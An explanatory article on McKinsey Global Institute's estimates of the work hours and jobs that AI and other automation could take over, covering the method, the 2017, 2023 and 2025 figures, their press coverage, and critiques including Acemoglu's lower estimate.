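# McKinsey Global Institute estimates of the work hours and jobs that AI could automate

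## How McKinsey turns occupations into automatable hours

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Since 2017 it has published estimates of how much paid work machines could do. The best known are a 2017 estimate of 400 million to 800 million workers displaced worldwide by 2030, a 2023 estimate that up to 30 percent of US work hours could be automated by 2030, and a 2025 estimate that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US work hours.

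These figures measure different things. The 57 percent is a technical automation potential, the share of current work hours that existing technology could in theory automate, including technology shown only in a laboratory. The 30 percent is a projection of automation adoption, the share of current work hours that machines will have taken over by a given year, after allowing for development time, cost and slow uptake. The 2017 range is adoption expressed as a number of people.

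Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, the report behind the 57 percent figure, state that McKinsey's partners fund MGI entirely and that no business, government or other institution commissions its work. However, McKinsey sells companies advice on adopting AI, partly through its AI arm, QuantumBlack, where Michael Chui, one of the report's authors, is a senior fellow. The report's last chapter is mostly questions for executives about redesigning their firms around AI. McKinsey therefore gains when executives believe that machines can do much of their companies' work. This incentive matters at the steps where MGI's own judgment determines the result, though it does not make the estimates wrong.

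### Activities and capabilities

MGI starts from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. MGI breaks about 800 occupations down into about 2,000 standard work activities, many of which recur across occupations. It then has to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each activity, because O*NET records how often they perform a task but not how many hours it takes. The calculation covers only paid hours, so it excludes housework and unpaid care.

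MGI then identifies the human capabilities each activity needs. *A Future That Works* (Manyika, Chui and colleagues, 2017) defines 18 capabilities in five groups: sensory perception; cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, planning and retrieving information; understanding and generating natural language; social and emotional capabilities; and physical capabilities, such as fine motor skills and mobility. For every activity, MGI judges whether it needs each capability and, if so, at what level: below the median person, at the median, or in roughly the top quarter of human performance. It rates existing technology on the same scale.

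An activity counts as automatable only if technology reaches the required level on every capability in its profile. Write R(a,c) for the level of capability c that activity a requires, and T(c) for the level that technology has reached. Then

A(a) = 1 if T(c) ≥ R(a,c) for every capability c, and A(a) = 0 otherwise.

With E(o) for the number of workers in occupation o, and h(o,a) for the hours that a worker in that occupation spends on activity a, the technical automation potential of the economy is

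P = Σ E(o) × h(o,a) × A(a) ÷ Σ E(o) × h(o,a),

where both sums run over all occupations and activities. Large occupations and time-consuming activities therefore weigh most.

Because of the all-or-nothing rule, MGI's estimate of automation potential can jump from one report to the next when only a few ratings change. If a machine excels at 17 capabilities but falls one level short on the eighteenth, the activity doesn't count as automatable. Once MGI raises that last rating by a level, all the hours of every activity that lacked only that level become automatable.

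### Development time, cost and uptake

MGI adds three delays between potential and adoption. Someone has to turn the capabilities into a working product for a particular use, the product has to become cheap enough, and businesses then have to take it up. In the model, uptake begins only when the product costs no more than the human labor it would replace. The same product reaches that point earlier in high-wage countries and in well-paid occupations.

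After that, uptake follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as the last employers adopt the technology. In 2017 MGI fitted the curve to the histories of 25 earlier technologies, which took roughly 5 to 16 years from commercial availability to reach half of their eventual users and roughly 8 to 28 years to reach 90 percent. The hours of an activity automated by year t equal its current hours multiplied by S(t − s), where S(n) is the height of the curve n years after uptake begins and s is the first year in which a product exists and is profitable to use.

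Those ranges are wide because past adoption is a weak guide to how fast a new technology will spread. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that by 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, although the technology had been available since the mid-2000s.

MGI uses scenarios to handle the uncertainty. It asks experts when technology will reach each level of each capability, and their answers give a range of dates. The early scenario combines the earliest dates with short development times and the fast curve, while the late scenario combines the latest dates with long development times and the slow curve. The midpoint scenario is halfway between them. Automation comes sooner in the early scenario, so that scenario gives the higher share for any given year. MGI doesn't assign probabilities to the early and late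 scenarios or claim that the midpoint is the most likely outcome.

McKinsey gives an early and a late value even for the potential of existing technology, which may reflect disagreement among experts about what machines can already do. The 57 percent figure for the United States is the late value, and the early one is 65 percent. McKinsey leads with the late value, though the early one is more striking. The European edition of *Agents, robots, and us*, which covers ten countries, also uses the late value in its main chart.

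### An invented example

A hypothetical claims clerk works 40 hours a week on four activities. All the numbers below are invented, and the table shows only three of the capabilities. Level 0 means the activity does not need the capability, level 1 is below the human median, level 2 is the median and level 3 is the top quarter.

| Activity | Hours per week | Language | Social sensing | Fine motor skills | Automatable? |
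|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying claim forms into a database | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Answering routine written questions | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Settling disputes with claimants | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Inspecting damaged goods | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| *Level of existing technology* | | *2* | *1* | *1* | |

Technology can handle the language needed to settle disputes but not the social sensing, so none of the ten hours the clerk spends on them count as automatable. The automatable activities take up 24 of the clerk's 40 hours, so the job's technical automation potential is 60 percent.

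With the same technical potential, the occupation's projected adoption in 2035 ranges from 4 to 46 percent of the week. In the early scenario, a product that copies forms is available and costs less than a clerk by 2027. Eight years later, adoption on the fast curve reaches 90 percent, which automates 14.4 hours. A product that answers questions costs less than a clerk from 2030, and adoption reaches 50 percent after five years, which adds 4 hours. The total is 18.4 hours, or 46 percent of the week. In the late scenario, the form-copying product costs less than a clerk only from 2029, and after six years on the slow curve its adoption is about 10 percent, or 1.6 hours. The question-answering product still costs more than a clerk in 2035, so the total stays at 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of the week. The midpoint of the two scenarios is 10 hours, or 25 percent.

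Suppose there are 1,000 such clerks, who together work 40,000 hours a week. At the midpoint, machines take over 10,000 of those hours, or 250 full-time equivalents at 40 hours per full-time worker. The 2017 report would count this as 250 displaced workers, meaning people whose current work machines take over, whether or not they find other work.

Those 250 need not lose their jobs. On average each clerk has lost ten hours of tasks, and the employer may fill the time with disputes that used to wait. If the number of claims rises by 20 percent, the old method would need 1,200 clerks, but with a quarter of the work automated the firm needs 900, which is 100 fewer than it has now. If 100 clerks retire in the meantime, nobody has to leave. If fewer retire, up to 100 face what MGI calls an occupational transition, a move to a different occupation because demand for their present one has fallen.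 If claims stay flat and the employer uses all the saved hours to reduce staff, it cuts all 250 posts. Predicting job losses from automatable hours therefore also requires assumptions about demand, retirement and employers' choices.

The gap is just as wide in MGI's own results. McKinsey (2024) reported that machines could take over 30 percent of US work hours by 2030, alongside an estimate of almost 12 million occupational transitions. In a workforce of about 160 million, 30 percent of the hours would equal nearly 50 million full-time equivalents. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Workforce in motion* that automation reduces the demand for labor, but not one for one.

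### Objections to task-based ratings

The capability ratings are MGI's own judgment. MGI publishes the scheme, the definitions and a technical appendix, which are enough for an outsider to rebuild the model's structure but not its results. Most importantly, it does not publish the level it assigned to each capability for each of the 2,000 activities. When the estimated automation potential rises from one report to the next, readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from better machines and how much from stricter or more generous ratings. Ramírez and colleagues fairly describe their results as model outputs and "not measurements of observed change", but this does not help readers check them.

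Other researchers have built ratings that outsiders can rerun. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an open index of occupational exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Language models do the rating, and the prompts are in an appendix. An open index still depends on its raters' judgment, however. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) has nine AI raters score exposure and carries their disagreement into the labor-market estimates. A single set of ratings, whether from consultants or one language model, does not show the error that comes from differences between raters.

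The formula also overstates the savings by treating each activity as if it could be removed from a job without affecting the rest. The invented clerk settles disputes partly from memory of the forms. If a machine copies them, the clerk has to read the file before each call and check it for mistakes, so some of the 16 hours come back as new work.

The method can also understate the hours that could be automated. Yee and colleagues determine the capabilities an activity needs from how people do it now, but a machine may not have to do it the same way. If an insurer moves its claims to an online form, nobody has to copy them, so the insurer doesn't need a machine that can read them. MGI has partly addressed this objection. Its earlier studies examined single activities, while the 2025 report also examines workflows, the sequences in which activities fit together, and concludes that redesigning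 them brings larger gains. But the report still defines technical automation potential activity by activity, so the objection still applies to its 57 percent estimate.

A third difficulty is that people with the same job title do different things. The best-known dispute over this was about Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), not MGI's work. Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers. They trained a statistical classifier on those labels and on nine O*NET measures of skills that are hard to automate, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent, their threshold for high risk, held 47 percent of US jobs.

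Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn responded to Frey and Osborne in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They started with Frey and Osborne's probabilities but related them to the tasks that individual workers reported in an international survey of adult skills, so two people in the same occupation could receive different scores. The share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent because many workers in occupations rated high-risk reported tasks that are hard to automate. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey did neither group work nor face-to-face work.

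MGI has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that it rates activities, not whole occupations. On that basis, Manyika and colleagues found in 2017 that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, even though about half of all working time was technically automatable. This is a good but partial answer, because MGI still assumes that everyone in an occupation spends the week on the same average mix of activities.

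Averaging across the workers in an occupation affects a count of jobs more than a total of hours. Suppose that half of the invented clerks spend 32 hours a week on automatable activities and the other half spend 16. The average is still 24 hours and the occupation's potential is still 60 percent, so the total of hours is right as long as the average is. But if a job is at high risk when machines could do more than 70 percent of it, a count of high-risk jobs based on the average week would include none of the clerks, while one based on individual weeks would include half of them. The objection therefore has more force against job counts such as Frey and Osborne's, and against any conversion of MGI's hours into particular people, than against the hours themselves. And because 47 and 9 percent are shares of jobs, they can't be used to confirm or refute a figure of 57 percent of hours.

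*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tests how well exposure scores predict AI use, though it examines other researchers' indices, not MGI's. It compares the scores with survey answers from 2025 and 2026 on whether people use generative AI at work. Some widely used indices track reported use closely. Exposure to the machine learning that preceded generative AI does not explain who uses the newer tools, and the change in an occupation's exposure predicts use better than the level of exposure does. If the same holds for MGI's ratings, its headline automation potential is a poor guide to where AI is spreading now, because it is a level and combines old software, industrial robots and language models.

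Part of the link between the exposure index and AI use may arise because people in more exposed occupations use more technology in general. In a sample of 5,762 workers, *Nine Raters, One Index* finds that people in these occupations report more AI use, but the estimated effect falls by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149, once the analysis controls for their use of three other workplace technologies. Records of actual AI use are also an imperfect measure, because each AI service has a different mix of users. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) tests how much the choice of platform matters by substituting data from different platforms into published exposure methods.

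The link to employment is weaker still. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares five exposure measures, including Frey and Osborne's, and cautions against using such measures to predict specific economic consequences. It cites Baek and Lee's work on South Korea, one of the most heavily robotized economies, where one AI-exposure measure is associated with higher employment. Yee and colleagues themselves report both slowdowns and growth. Hiring of entry-level programmers has reportedly slowed, while the number of US radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, though AI has been trained to read their scans for a decade.

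## The 2017 estimate of 400 million to 800 million displaced workers

MGI published two reports on automation in 2017. *A Future That Works*, from January, dealt mainly with what machines could do. It estimated that 49 percent of paid working time worldwide could technically be automated, equal to the hours of about 1.2 billion full-time workers. In the United States, the share was 81 percent for physical work in predictable settings, such as an assembly line, and 69 percent for processing data, but only 9 percent for managing people. Because most occupations mix such activities, machines could do all of the work in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but at least 30 percent of it in about 60 percent of occupations.

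The January report also projected that, in its midpoint scenario, machines would do half of the world's current work by about 2055, though this could happen up to 20 years earlier or later. Existing technology could in theory already do almost half, so most of the projected wait came from delays in adopting it.

MGI expected automation to add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to annual global productivity growth. This estimate was based on the assumption that all workers displaced by automation would find other work and be as productive as before. MGI's second report of the year examined whether there would be enough work for them.

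### The missing lower half of the range

*Jobs lost, jobs gained* (Manyika, Lund and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much work machines would take over and how much new demand for labor would arise between 2016 and 2030. It covered 46 countries, which produce almost 90 percent of world output, and gave results for three adoption scenarios.

| Worldwide, 2016–2030 | Late scenario | Midpoint scenario | Early scenario |
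|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | about 10 million | 400 million | 800 million |
| Share of the global workforce | close to 0% | about 15% | about 30% |
| Displaced workers who must change occupation | under 10 million | 75 million | 375 million |

The well-known range of 400 million to 800 million displaced workers runs from the midpoint to the early scenario, so it covers only the upper half of MGI's results. Almost any pace of automation up to 2030 would displace a number of workers within the full range of 10 million to 800 million, which makes the estimate hard to refute and of little use for planning.

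The shorter range in press reports came from Manyika and colleagues, who led with 400 million to 800 million people who could be displaced and need new jobs. They explained that the two numbers came from the midpoint and early scenarios. McKinsey staff were more careful in Quartz, where they gave 400 million as the midpoint of a range from "almost nobody" to 800 million. A later summary by the McKinsey Global Institute also starts with the midpoint, at about 15 percent of the global workforce.

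### Why the shares differ between countries

In the United States, automation displaces 39 million workers (23 percent of the workforce) in the midpoint scenario and 73 million (44 percent) in the early scenario. The midpoint shares for the other countries that MGI studied closely are 26 percent in Japan, 24 percent in Germany, 16 percent in China, 13 percent in Mexico and 9 percent in India.

These differences come mainly from wages, because machines take longer to become worth buying where labor is cheap. A robot that pays for itself in a German warehouse in 2025 may still cost more than Indian warehouse workers in 2030. Technical automation potential does not explain the differences, since *A Future That Works* put it higher in India (52 percent) than in the United States (46 percent).

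Low wages probably protect jobs less from software than from robots, because each robot costs money to build and maintain, while another copy of a program costs very little. The gap between rich and poor countries in the 2017 figures therefore depends on how much of the automation MGI expected to be physical, and on its guesses about prices more than a decade ahead.

### New demand for labor

Manyika and colleagues also estimated that, if economic trends continued, new demand for labor would reach 390 million to 590 million full-time equivalents by 2030. The largest source would be rising income, especially in developing countries, where hundreds of millions of people would buy more goods and services. Consumer goods alone would account for 250 million to 280 million jobs. Aging populations would need more nurses and care workers, and companies would hire more people to develop and run new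 technology.

Another 165 million to 300 million jobs depended on choices that governments and businesses had not yet made. Most would come from extra spending on buildings and infrastructure, and 50 million to 90 million would come from paying for work that families now do unpaid, such as childcare and cooking. The two estimates total 555 million to 890 million jobs. They leave out occupations that do not exist yet, which the McKinsey staff writing in Quartz expected to employ 8 to 9 percent of the labor supply in 2030.

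In the midpoint scenario, the new demand for labor expected from current trends roughly matches or exceeds the 400 million displaced workers. In the early scenario, that demand falls well short of the 800 million displaced, and even with all the extra investment, only the top of the estimated range of demand is high enough. MGI's optimism about jobs therefore depended on the pace of automation as well as on economic growth.

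Even if the number of new jobs worldwide matched the number lost, people entering the labor force would need jobs too. There would be many of them in India and Mexico, while the workforces of Germany and Japan were set to shrink. New jobs also do not necessarily appear where the displaced workers are. An American payroll clerk cannot easily take a construction job in India, or even in the next town.

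As historical support for the estimate, the report calculated that the personal computer had created 15.8 million more US jobs than it destroyed since 1980, mostly in occupations that use computers rather than in making them. Such precedents show that large displacement and rising employment can occur together, but they are weaker evidence about technology that can also do much of the new work.

### Displaced, changing occupation or unemployed

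MGI calculated the number of displaced workers in these estimates by converting automated hours into full-time equivalents, not by counting people who had lost their jobs. The calculation therefore does not support a literal reading of MGI's statements about people who would need new jobs.

Fewer workers must change occupation than are displaced, because growing demand can keep some displaced workers in the same line of work. In the midpoint scenario, about one in five displaced workers worldwide has to change occupation. In the early scenario, nearly one in two does, because displacement doubles and the growth in demand does not keep up.

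In the United States, 16 million workers (41 percent of those displaced) would have to change occupation in the midpoint scenario, and 54 million (74 percent) in the early scenario. The higher number is about a third of the workforce. These shares are higher than the global ones because US demand for labor grows more slowly than demand in developing countries.

Our World in Data (2026) defines the unemployment rate as the share of the labor force without a job, actively looking for one and available to start soon. Whether displacement raises this rate depends largely on how quickly people find other work. In Manyika and colleagues' model, if displaced workers found new jobs within a year, the economy stayed at full employment and wages grew faster than they would have without automation. If many of them took years, unemployment rose in the short to medium term and wages faced downward pressure.

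### How the press reported the figures

Much of the coverage confused these categories. In the *Fortune* article *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, Meyer (2017) wrote that 400 million to 800 million of today's jobs "will be automated" by 2030. This presented two scenarios as a forecast and a quantity of work hours as whole jobs. Later in the article, Meyer quoted Susan Lund, a co-author of the report, who expected enough jobs for everyone "in most scenarios".

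The technology site Futurism went further with its headline *McKinsey Finds Automation Could Eradicate a Third of America’s Workforce by 2030*. In MGI's report, a third was the upper estimate of the share of US workers who would have to change occupation. An agency story published by TechCentral as *Automation could kill 800m jobs worldwide* (2017) gave 400 million as the figure for slower automation, so its readers would have mistaken the midpoint for the minimum. Some reporters did better. Hsu's *Discover* article, *The Big Caveat on AI and Future Work*, mentioned the displaced workers and the new jobs in the same sentence.

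### The record since 2017

The mass unemployment that the headlines implied has not happened. In January 2018 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, put unemployment in 2017 at 5.6 percent, or more than 192 million people, according to the International Social Security Association's notice *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2018). By January 2025 the rate had fallen to 5 percent, the lowest since the ILO's series began in 1991, according to Zawya. The ILO projected a rate of 4.9 percent, or 186 million people, for 2026, according to Lennon's *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026).

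By these numbers, employment grew from about 3.2 billion people in 2017 to about 3.6 billion in 2026. The size of the increase is approximate because the ILO revises its estimates, but employment clearly rose. Even if automation had caused all of the world's unemployment, the number of unemployed people would be less than half of MGI's midpoint figure for 2030.

However, this is stronger evidence against the headlines than against MGI's estimate. The change in total employment is the number of jobs created minus the number eliminated, so an increase of about 400 million could mean that employers created 400 million jobs and eliminated none, or created 800 million and eliminated 400 million. Much of the growth also has little to do with technology. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026) projected that employment would grow by 3.1 percent in low-income countries in 2026 and shrink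 by 0.1 percent in high-income ones, where the population is aging.

In poor countries, unemployment is an especially weak sign of displacement. Few people there can afford to go without an income while they look for work, so someone who loses a factory job may start selling goods on the street and count as employed. Lennon cites the ILO's estimate that 2.1 billion people would work informally in 2026, with limited access to social protection and little job security. Displacement could push people into worse work without changing the unemployment rate.

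Nobody counts the workers whom automation displaces worldwide, and national statistics do not provide the missing figures. Every two years the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys people who have lost long-held jobs. The survey records whether the employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished the position, but not whether a machine took over the tasks. Ordinary turnover would also hide much of the displacement, since MGI's midpoint for the United States is fewer than 3 million displaced workers a year and US employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people in a normal year.

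Global unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 rose from 12.3 percent in 2024 to 12.4 percent in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World youth unemployment rate rose last year*. It rose much more steeply in North America, from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 9.8 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Le chômage des jeunes progresse dans le monde (OIT)* (2026).

The ILO report behind both articles found that 6.1 percent of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 were in occupations highly exposed to AI. Many were middle-skilled jobs of types that had declined since 2023, especially clerical and administrative jobs. This decline fits MGI's scenarios, since MGI had expected office support to shrink in rich countries. But according to Xinhua, the ILO also blamed slow economic growth, weak job creation and geopolitical tension for the trend in youth employment. The fall in clerical jobs does not show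 how much each factor contributed.

The estimate also runs to 2030. Because uptake follows an S-shaped curve, displacement could start slowly and still reach the midpoint scenario. A proper test would compare the hours that people in each occupation spent on each activity in 2016 with the hours they spend now, then separate the effect of automation from other causes of change. No such test appears to have been published. Since July 2024, Manyika and colleagues' web article has carried a note introducing a summary of MGI's newer research. By then, that research included a 2023 report that moved the expected dates of automation earlier.

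## The 2023 estimate that 30 percent of US hours could be automated by 2030

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave anyone with a web browser access to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code from patterns in large amounts of data. McKinsey revised its automation estimates in two reports the following summer. *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, covered the world economy. *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2023), published in July, used the revised estimates to project how much US work machines would take over by 2030.

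### New ratings for language and reasoning

The June report raised its estimate of the share of working time that existing technology could technically automate from about half to between 60 and 70 percent. This worldwide estimate is based on 47 countries with about 80 percent of the world's employment. Its low and high ends probably correspond to the late and early scenarios, respectively. For the United States alone, Ellingrud and colleagues report an increase from 44 to 62 percent in the midpoint scenario.

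McKinsey kept the structure of its model but changed its ratings of the technology. Most of the increase came from a higher rating for one capability, understanding natural language, which is required for activities that take up a quarter of all working time. One rating could have such a large effect because of the model's all-or-nothing rule. The potential for automating the management and development of staff rose from 16 to 49 percent, while the potential for automating physical work changed much less.

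The experts McKinsey consulted also gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2017 for when they expected technology to match the median person. A chart in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* compares their answers. The dates below are approximate and appear to be the latest in each range.

| Capability | Latest date given in 2017 | Latest date given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 |
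| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 |

The earliest date for understanding language also moved, from 2027 to 2023. By McKinsey's own rating, technology reached the median human level four years before the most optimistic date from 2017. That rating may have been generous, since Ellingrud and colleagues warned that the new tools could produce inaccurate results. Still, the 2017 experts clearly expected progress in language and reasoning to be much slower than it was.

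The gap between the early and late scenarios narrowed in 2023, which McKinsey took as a sign of greater confidence about when technology would reach each level. The experts' record gave little reason for more confidence, because they had misjudged the arrival of language models by years and could misjudge the next advance too.

The new ratings moved the midpoint date for automating half of the world's current work from 2053 to 2045, and the full range from 2035–2070 to 2030–2060. McKinsey called this an acceleration of roughly a decade, although the midpoint moved by eight years.

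### From 21.5 to 29.5 percent

Ellingrud and colleagues estimated that machines would take over 29.5 percent of current US work hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. Generative AI accounts for only 8 of those 29.5 percentage points, and the rest comes from other technology such as industrial robots and document-processing software.

The 30 percent figure is the midpoint of a range from 3.7 to 55.3 percent, according to a footnote, although the phrase "up to 30 percent" in the report's summary makes it look like a maximum. The contribution of generative AI is just as uncertain, at 1 percentage point in the late scenario and 15 in the early one.

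Some press coverage attributed the full 30 percent to generative AI. In the *Fortune* article *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says*, Confino (2023) wrote that generative AI would automate 30 percent of the hours of people who stay in their jobs. The next paragraph correctly gave about 22 percent as the share that would be automated without generative AI.

Generative AI increased projected automation most in professional work. For professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), it raised the projected share of hours automated by 16 percentage points, to 30 percent, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Accelerated adoption of AI could automate 30% of Americans’ work hours*. The share in education also rose by 16 points, but from a lower base, to 23 percent. MGI expected most job losses to be in other occupations.

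| US occupational group | Points added by generative AI, 2030 | Change in demand for workers, 2022–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| STEM professionals | 16 | +23% |
| Education and workforce training | 16 | +3% |
| Creatives and arts management | 15 | +11% |
| Business and legal professionals | 14 | +7% |
| Office support | 7 | –18% |
| Customer service and sales | 6 | –13% |

In MGI's model, demand for software and digital services grows faster than automation reduces the need for STEM workers. Office support has no comparable source of growth, and older software could already do much of its routine data work. Ellingrud and colleagues projected 1.6 million fewer jobs for clerks, 830,000 fewer for retail salespeople, 710,000 fewer for administrative assistants and 630,000 fewer for cashiers.

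### The 12 million occupational transitions

Ellingrud and colleagues expected 11.8 million US workers to need a different occupation by 2030. Office support accounted for 4.7 million of these transitions, customer service and sales for 2.7 million, production work for 1.4 million and food services for 1.2 million. Workers earning $30,800 to $38,200 a year were up to 14 times as likely to need a new occupation as the highest earners. The risk was somewhat lower for people who earned less than that, partly because replacing such low-paid workers may not be worth the cost.

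Automation is only one cause of these moves. The model also includes online shopping, remote work, the shift away from fossil fuels, and growing demand for health care. MGI adds up the declines in shrinking occupations and subtracts expected retirements, so the result estimates necessary moves, not layoffs.

The 12 million transitions work out at about 1.5 million a year, fewer than the roughly 1.9 million a year in the United States between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic. MGI derived both figures from net declines in occupations because it could not follow individual workers.

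The report offers little evidence on whether automation will cause lasting unemployment. Ellingrud and colleagues wrote that their research did not lead them to estimate job losses, though they could not rule them out in the short term. But they took total employment in 2030 from US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, which assume full employment that year. The model can therefore show which occupations grow or shrink, but not whether there will be enough jobs overall.

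### The European estimate

*A new future of work* (Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2024) extended the projection to nine European Union countries and the United Kingdom. In the midpoint scenario, machines take over 27 percent of current work hours there by 2030, or 20 percent without generative AI. By 2035 the share reaches 45 percent in Europe and 48 percent in the United States.

Automating similar shares of hours would affect workers differently in Europe and the United States. Europe would need up to 12 million occupational transitions by 2030. That is about twice the annual rate before the pandemic, because Europeans change occupation less often than Americans. Hazan and colleagues doubted that Europe would move so fast and added a slower scenario, halfway between the late scenario and the midpoint, with 8.5 million transitions.

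They also acknowledged that their model leaves out an important effect of automation on prices. If machines make a product cheaper, people may buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and either choice changes which workers employers need.

### Acemoglu's lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expected AI to have a much smaller effect. According to MIT's Sloan School of Management, he estimated that AI could profitably perform only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years and would raise US GDP by about 1 percent over that period.

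Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated as a draft in 2024, based the estimate on a version of Hulten's theorem. This theorem implies that the gain in productivity for the whole economy is approximately the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The calculation has four factors:

- AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks.
- Using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those tasks, a proportion taken from research on computer vision.
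- AI would save 27 percent of the labor cost of each such task, the average in early experiments.
- Labor makes up 57 percent of the cost of the tasks.

The first two factors give 4.6 percent of tasks, the source of the "about 5 percent". All four give

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007,

or a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. The gain is in total factor productivity, which measures output for a given amount of labor and capital. The 2024 draft put the upper limit at 0.71 percent, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Acemoglu later lowered it to 0.66 percent. Acemoglu argued that even this could be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. Many later uses of AI would involve work that depends on context and has no objective measure of success.

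The difference between 5 and 30 percent comes mostly from scope. MGI's figure includes all automation, while Acemoglu's covers only the new effects of AI, so the closest match is the 8 points that MGI attributes to generative AI. Acemoglu counts 19.9 percent of tasks as exposed to AI, which is similar to the 18 points that MGI's revised ratings added to US technical potential. In Acemoglu's calculation, employers find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed work within ten years, while MGI's 8 points are about 44 percent of its 18. The comparison is rough because hours and tasks are different units, but it suggests that the remaining gap comes mainly from different estimates of how much automation will be profitable.

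Acemoglu's assumption on this point looks too low for office work. A computer vision system may need cameras, training images and engineers for each workplace, whereas a company can give its staff a language model through an ordinary software subscription. Ellingrud and colleagues expected faster adoption for this reason. But even if the subscription is cheap, the company still has to pay for checking the model's work or reorganizing a department around it.

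The estimates of productivity growth differ much more. Ellingrud and colleagues estimated that generative AI could add 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth through 2030. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, notes that Acemoglu's total comes to about 0.06 percent a year. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity rather than labor productivity, but the gap comes mainly from the value each calculation gives to automated work. MGI assumes that workers can spend every automated hour producing something else, while Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only about a quarter of a task's labor cost.

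### Replies to Acemoglu

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) objects that Acemoglu's estimate applies to one generation of technology and cannot account for later improvements in AI. This is a serious weakness in a ten-year forecast because better models can perform more tasks and save more time on each, so at least two of the four factors should rise. MGI's experience with its 2017 forecasts shows that such ratings can go out of date quickly.

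*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts newer data into Acemoglu's formula. It keeps the 19.9 percent of tasks and the 57 percent labor share but leaves out the 23 percent reduction for profitability. It also replaces the 27 percent saving with a productivity effect of 175.1 percent, projected from experiments in which professionals worked with models of different sizes. The result is

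0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20,

a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, or 30 times Acemoglu's.

This is probably too high, because the formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. If workers produce 175 percent more per hour, each unit of output takes about 36 percent as much time as before, a saving of 64 percent. Using 64 percent in the formula lowers the gain to about 7 percent. This is still roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate, but it assumes that using AI will be profitable for every exposed task.

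### Why AI use is not the same as automated hours

If adoption rose in a straight line from zero in 2022 to 29.5 percent in 2030, about 15 percent of the original hours would have been automated by the end of 2026, including 4 percentage points through generative AI. The share could be lower on the model's S-shaped curve.

Surveys of AI use do not measure this share. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but it counts a company as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI answers every customer. Individuals can also use AI often while their employers use it little. McKinsey found in 2023 that most workers it surveyed had tried generative AI, but about 60 percent of sales and marketing leaders said their organizations rarely or never used it.

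Asking workers how many hours they use AI is a closer measure, but an hour spent working with AI is still an hour of human work. When 40 McKinsey developers tested generative AI, they wrote new code in 35 to 45 percent less time, but saved less than 10 percent on highly complex tasks. Suppose AI cuts a developer's weekly coding time from ten hours to six for the same work. A survey of use would record six hours, and one of time saved would record four. MGI's model would count all ten hours as automatable if AI could do the whole activity, and none if it could not.

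Time saved is therefore the best of these measures for testing MGI's projection, but it also misses some automation. If a chatbot handles a customer's complaint from start to finish, no employee reports the time saved. Surveys limited to generative AI also leave out the robots and older software behind most of the 29.5 percent, so low reported savings would cast doubt only on the 8 points from generative AI.

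## The 2025 and 2026 estimates

In a November 2025 MGI report, Yee and colleagues estimated that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US work hours, and described the figure as "not a forecast of job losses". *Workforce in motion*, published by Ramírez and colleagues in September 2026, estimates how many US jobs automation could remove by 2035 and how many growth could add.

### What the 57 percent contains

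MGI now calls any machine that does nonphysical work an agent, and any machine that does physical work a robot. Neither has to use AI, so an old payroll program counts as an agent. Under these definitions, agents could do the work that takes up 44 percent of US work hours, and robots 13 percent.

| Type of work | Share of US work hours | Machines could do | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical | 65% | 44% | 21% |
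| Physical | 35% | 13% | 22% |
| All work | 100% | 57% | 43% |

Machines could do about two-thirds of nonphysical work but little more than a third of physical work. Much of the nonphysical work left to people depends on social and emotional skills, such as noticing that a student is confused. Most physical work still needs dexterity and awareness of the surroundings that robots lack. Robots are also expensive. Yee and colleagues estimate that an advanced humanoid robot costs $150,000 to $500,000 and that the cost would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use.

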